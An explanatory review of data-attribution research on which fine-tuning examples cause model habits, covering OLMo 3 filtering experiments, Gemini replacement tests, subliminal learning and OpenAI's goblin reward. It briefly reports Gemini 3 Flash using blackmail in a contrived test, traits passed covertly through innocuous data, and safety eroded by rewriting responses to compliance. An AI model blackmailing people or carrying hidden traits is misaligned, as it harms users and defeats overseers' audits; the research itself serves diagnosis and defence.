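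The judge's task was easy because risky financial advice looks nothing like ordinary conversation. When Paulo and colleagues used a dataset in which every example was bad, EKFAC found the more damaging examples, but a harmfulness classifier did not. Rosser and Lee's test also doesn't show that any of these methods could find a few dozen bad examples among thousands, because half of the examples in their mix were bad.

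### Seven ordinary habits

For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee started with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's fine-tuning data, and chose seven habits that became more common: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese Communist Party, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while trying to redirect the user. They wrote 100 test questions for each habit.

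They ranked the examples for each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Removing the top 10% worked no better than removing a random 10% for any habit except refusal, and removing 25% didn't help much more. One apparent success came from a probe, which reduced talk of ethical frameworks, but that model had barely learned to be an assistant and scored like a model with no fine-tuning on every other habit.

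The failure on validating feelings is the most surprising, because the number of examples removed (2,500) was about 50 times the number that contained "valid" and a word like "feelings".

For the both-sides habit, they also removed more and more of the data, either in the judge's order or in random order. The habit declined at about the same rate in both cases.

They then fine-tuned the model on narrow slices of the data. Training on coding problems alone made it lean liberal and present both sides of an issue, and so did training on reasoning and science problems alone. The model also used bold type and validated feelings more often, though the increases were smaller than with the full data. Refusals did not increase.

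When the researchers added the top 25% of examples for refusal, as ranked by the judge or the probe, to the coding problems, the model started refusing again. Removing these examples had weakened refusal, so the two results together are good evidence that the examples cause it.

Bold type gave the opposite result. The researchers deleted the asterisks that mark bold text in the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. The experiment didn't use a ranking, so a bad ranking can't explain this.

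### Taught by everything, or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. One is that fine-tuning teaches these habits through faint traces in nearly all of the data. The other is that the model already had an assistant persona with these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-like data elicits it. On the second view, training on a solved coding problem can elicit the persona, including its politics, without teaching the model anything about politics.

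Several experiments favour the persona explanation for OLMo 3. Its mid-training used 100 billion tokens heavy in code, mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following, including an earlier collection of assistant conversations that Ai2 partly reused for fine-tuning. When the researchers made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay,", its behaviour moved towards the fine-tuned model's on most of the habits without any further training. It matched the fine-tuned model on some habits, but its refusal behaviour did not change.

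The researchers also cut off answers just before a habit appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. For most habits, it behaved much like the fine-tuned model. The clear exceptions were refusal and validation of feelings, which fine-tuning does seem to have taught.

Validation of feelings is still a puzzle because the model learned it in fine-tuning, from material that looks rare, yet filtering failed to remove it. Redundancy could be the reason. If 50 examples teach a habit and any ten of them are enough, a method that finds and removes 38 leaves 12, which can still teach it. A habit may therefore still have a short list of causes even when filtering fails to remove it.

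To reduce the role of mid-training, the researchers repeated some experiments on a version of OLMo 3 from before that stage. This model had to train four times as long to become a coherent assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings, and training on a narrow slice reproduced the habits less well. We would expect both results if mid-training had supplied part of the persona. But filtering still removed less of the habits than the researchers had expected, so faint traces across the fine-tuning data may matter too.

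The two explanations are also hard to separate because both can be true. If every example nudges the model towards the same persona, every example slightly influences every habit in the bundle. The explanations differ mainly in what a developer should do next. She can change a habit that the data teaches by rewriting the data throughout, but if the persona came from an earlier stage, she may have to change that stage instead.

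### How far to trust the OLMo result

In this exploratory project, the researchers simplified fine-tuning by training a LoRA adapter of rank 64 instead of the full model. The rank sets the adapter's size. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a rank-64 adapter has about 3% as many parameters as the layer itself. Their model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's own fine-tuned model and 14.5% for the mid-trained one. Some of the measured change in habits may therefore be a change in how often the model behaved like an assistant at all.

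The tests could also miss moderate effects. With 100 answers from each model and a habit that appears in about half of them, two models must differ by about 14 percentage points before we can rule out chance with 95% confidence, and randomness in training would raise that threshold.

One reader of the study quickly tried to replicate the bold-type experiment, with help from Claude, and found that removing bold text did help if the removal covered the right data. This reader understood the original test to have covered only the coding data, although the write-up describes it as covering all the data. In the replication, 69% of the mid-trained model's answers already contained bold text, compared with 29% in the original, possibly because the questions were different. Another reader noted that OLMo's mid-training data resembles its fine-tuning data, so filtering only the fine-tuning data leaves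 similar examples in the mid-training data. The study also doesn't show what filtering pretraining data would do, as one of the researchers agreed.

### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into the same problem with Gemini 3 Flash, which, after fine-tuning, sometimes denied that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. To find out why, the team fine-tuned the underlying model on 10,000 of OLMo 3's prompts, changing only the source of the responses.

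Both behaviours appeared with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not with OLMo's original responses, which came from two other companies' models. So the responses were the main cause, and pretraining had not already determined the behaviours.

The team then looked for the responsible examples. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's on just those prompts removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when the team replaced or deleted the 540 prompts on which a model had role-played. After a deletion, the remaining Gemini responses seem to still teach the behaviour, whereas a replacement teaches the model to do something else.

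A small set of examples can therefore control a behaviour even when deleting the set doesn't change the behaviour. Which examples have a large effect depends on how the developer alters them, just as a single document's effect depends on whether its near-copy is still in the corpus.

Google DeepMind concludes that attribution is poorly suited to behaviours that any large enough part of the data would cause, because most attribution methods simulate removing a few examples. But the team found its 734 prompts by guessing that dates might matter, so its own method works only if someone starts with a good guess.

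*From Reweighting to Rewriting* combines replacement with an influence ranking to get four models to admit more often that they can't answer a question. It ranks 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EKFAC and takes the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600. In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines to give one. In a bottom-ranked example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a bluff.

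Deleting these examples or doubling their weight was not reliably better than doing the same to random ones. The researchers then kept the prompts but replaced the responses with stock phrases for declining to answer. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
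| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the chosen examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every model. The effect grew as the researchers rewrote more of the data, from 1.25% to 5%, whereas deleting more examples had no consistent effect.

The influence formula suggests why. Deleting an example takes away its old contribution, while rewriting it also adds a new one:

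predicted effect of deletion = −I(old example, q) ÷ N

predicted effect of rewriting = [I(new example, q) − I(old example, q)] ÷ N

If an example's old score is −0.2 and its new one is 3, rewriting it has a predicted effect 16 times as large as deleting it. This is only a rough guide, since rewriting is too big a change for a linear forecast to be accurate. In most of the models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples worked best, perhaps because many of the top-ranked responses already declined to answer.

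The results were less consistent for safety. The researchers replaced responses in training examples with stock phrases of compliance to see how far OLMo 2 7B's safety would fall. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 when they rewrote the top-ranked examples and to 0.63 when they rewrote random ones. On another benchmark, WildJailbreak, the scores were 0.33 and 0.35, so the ranking made little difference. When they rewrote responses towards refusal, the model refused more harmless requests.

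The ranking evidently contains useful information about where to intervene. But rewriting 1,600 responses also teaches the model something new, so a large change in behaviour doesn't show that the original examples caused the original behaviour. The result is good enough for a developer who wants to change her model, but much less informative for an auditor who wants to know where the behaviour came from.

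### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model passes a trait to another through data that shows no sign of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any response that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
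3. Fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says "cat". A judge that reads the training data can't find the cause, because there is nothing about cats to read.

Gradient methods don't depend on what the text means, so they might do better. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested EKFAC and two simpler gradient methods on three models. The methods identified the responsible data in some settings, but not reliably. They were compared with a strong baseline that looks for divergence tokens, the points in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. The baseline requires access to those other teachers, which an outside investigator is unlikely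 to have.

Even a perfect ranking might not help a reader much. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) observes that someone who traced the behaviour to the right data would still not know how the two were related. The top of the list might be "845, 778, 982". The useful explanation is that a cat-loving model wrote the numbers, but nothing in the documents shows where they came from.

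Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call the effect "fragile" because it depends heavily on the training set-up. In their test of a preference for wolves, Qwen2.5-7B said "wolf" in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 21% with an adapter of rank 8, 50% with rank 32 and 10% with rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained the full model instead of an adapter.

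The behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT said "wolf" 98% of the time under the same prompt and 1% of the time under Qwen's usual one. A developer who tested this student only with the usual prompt would not know there was a behaviour to trace.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning of animal preferences in all eight of the new fine-tuning tasks it tried. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of number lists, though these results don't show that it survives full fine-tuning. The paper also reports that the trait can be weakened without a list of documents, by finding a direction in the weight changes from fine-tuning and removing it. This doesn't harm the model's performance on the task.

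Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the Gemini results, because it normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. The date confusion passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash even though they started from different parameters.

### The reward behind the goblins

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did not come from a document. OpenAI found the source by narrowing down where the mentions appeared. When they increased again with GPT-5.4, the company checked which users were seeing them. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" style got about 78 times as many per response as everyone else.

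The instructions for the style called for playful language but didn't mention goblins, so they explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the nerdy style stood out because it favoured the outputs with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

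That did not explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked the habit during training, with and without the nerdy instructions, and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The reward applied only to the nerdy style, but the habit had spread beyond it, and training on the model's outputs could then reinforce it.

Ranking documents might have found the reused outputs, but it could easily have missed the reward. In reinforcement learning, an output's effect on the model depends on whether its reward is above or below average. If the average reward is 0.5, a goblin joke with a reward of 0.6 becomes more likely, and the same joke with a reward of 0.4 becomes less likely. The text is identical in both cases, so a method that looks only at the text can't tell whether training made the joke more or less likely.

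In March 2026, OpenAI retired the nerdy style. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because OpenAI made several changes, we can't tell how much each contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the nerdy style. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

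### Drawing a removal curve

A developer can test whether a few training examples cause a behaviour by drawing a removal curve. She removes the top-ranked 1% of the data, then 10%, then 25%, retrains the model each time and plots how much of the behaviour is left. She does the same with random examples. If a few examples cause the behaviour, the first curve drops sharply while the second barely moves.

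The table shows four invented cases for a habit that appears in 60% of answers when nothing has been removed.

| Cause of the habit | Top 1% removed | Top 10% removed | Top 25% removed | Random 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the examples carry five-sixths of the effect | 10% | 9% | 8% | 45% |
| Every example contributes equally | 59% | 54% | 45% | 45% |
| Any fifth of the data is enough | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
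| 50 examples teach it, any ten are enough, and the ranking misses 12 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last two rows are identical, although only one of the two habits has a short list of causes. Training on a slice of the data that contains none of the suspected examples can tell the two cases apart. In the third case the habit survives if the slice is large enough, and in the fourth it disappears. Rosser and Lee's coding-only experiment was therefore more informative than another round of filtering would have been.

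Real removal curves vary a lot. In a test from *LoRIF*, removing 128 of GPT-2's 232,585 training sequences for each query raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, by about 0.9. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked sequences lowered it by less than 0.1. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* removed influential sentences that bear only indirectly on a grammatical rule. In all 75 pairs of models, this reduced accuracy on the rule more than removing a matched random group did.

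A curve also depends on the ranking used to choose which examples to remove. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) trained a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Removing the 30% of examples that looked most helpful by gradient similarity cut the model's accuracy to chance (50%), while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked highest left it at about 56%. With only the influence ranking, the researchers would have underestimated how much a well-chosen 30% mattered. A developer should therefore try more than one ranking before concluding that a cause is spread across many examples, and test each ranking on planted examples about as rare as the ones she is looking for.

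A removal experiment needs a fair baseline. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* selected facts that one model had learned and found that a model retrained on the same data with a new seed learned only about 86% of them. Compared with the original model, any removal would therefore seem to lower the share of facts learned by about 14 points, even if it had no effect. The right comparison is with a model retrained on all the data. In the same experiments, removing every document labelled as supporting a set of 50 facts lowered that share by only 9 points. When the same number of documents was removed for each method, removing those that EKFAC ranked highest lowered it more than removing those chosen by keyword search, though the keyword search had found 76% of the labelled documents.

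Finally, she should check that the retrained models still work. If removing data makes a model worse at everything, as happened with Rosser and Lee's probe for ethical frameworks, a fall in the habit is weak evidence that the removed data caused it.

With three removal sizes, two orders and three seeds, the curves take 18 training runs, plus three with all the data. That is practical for a small adapter but not for pretraining. It makes sense to start by training on one unrelated slice, which takes a single run. If a model trained only on coding problems has the habit, searching for the documents that caused it will probably not be worthwhile.
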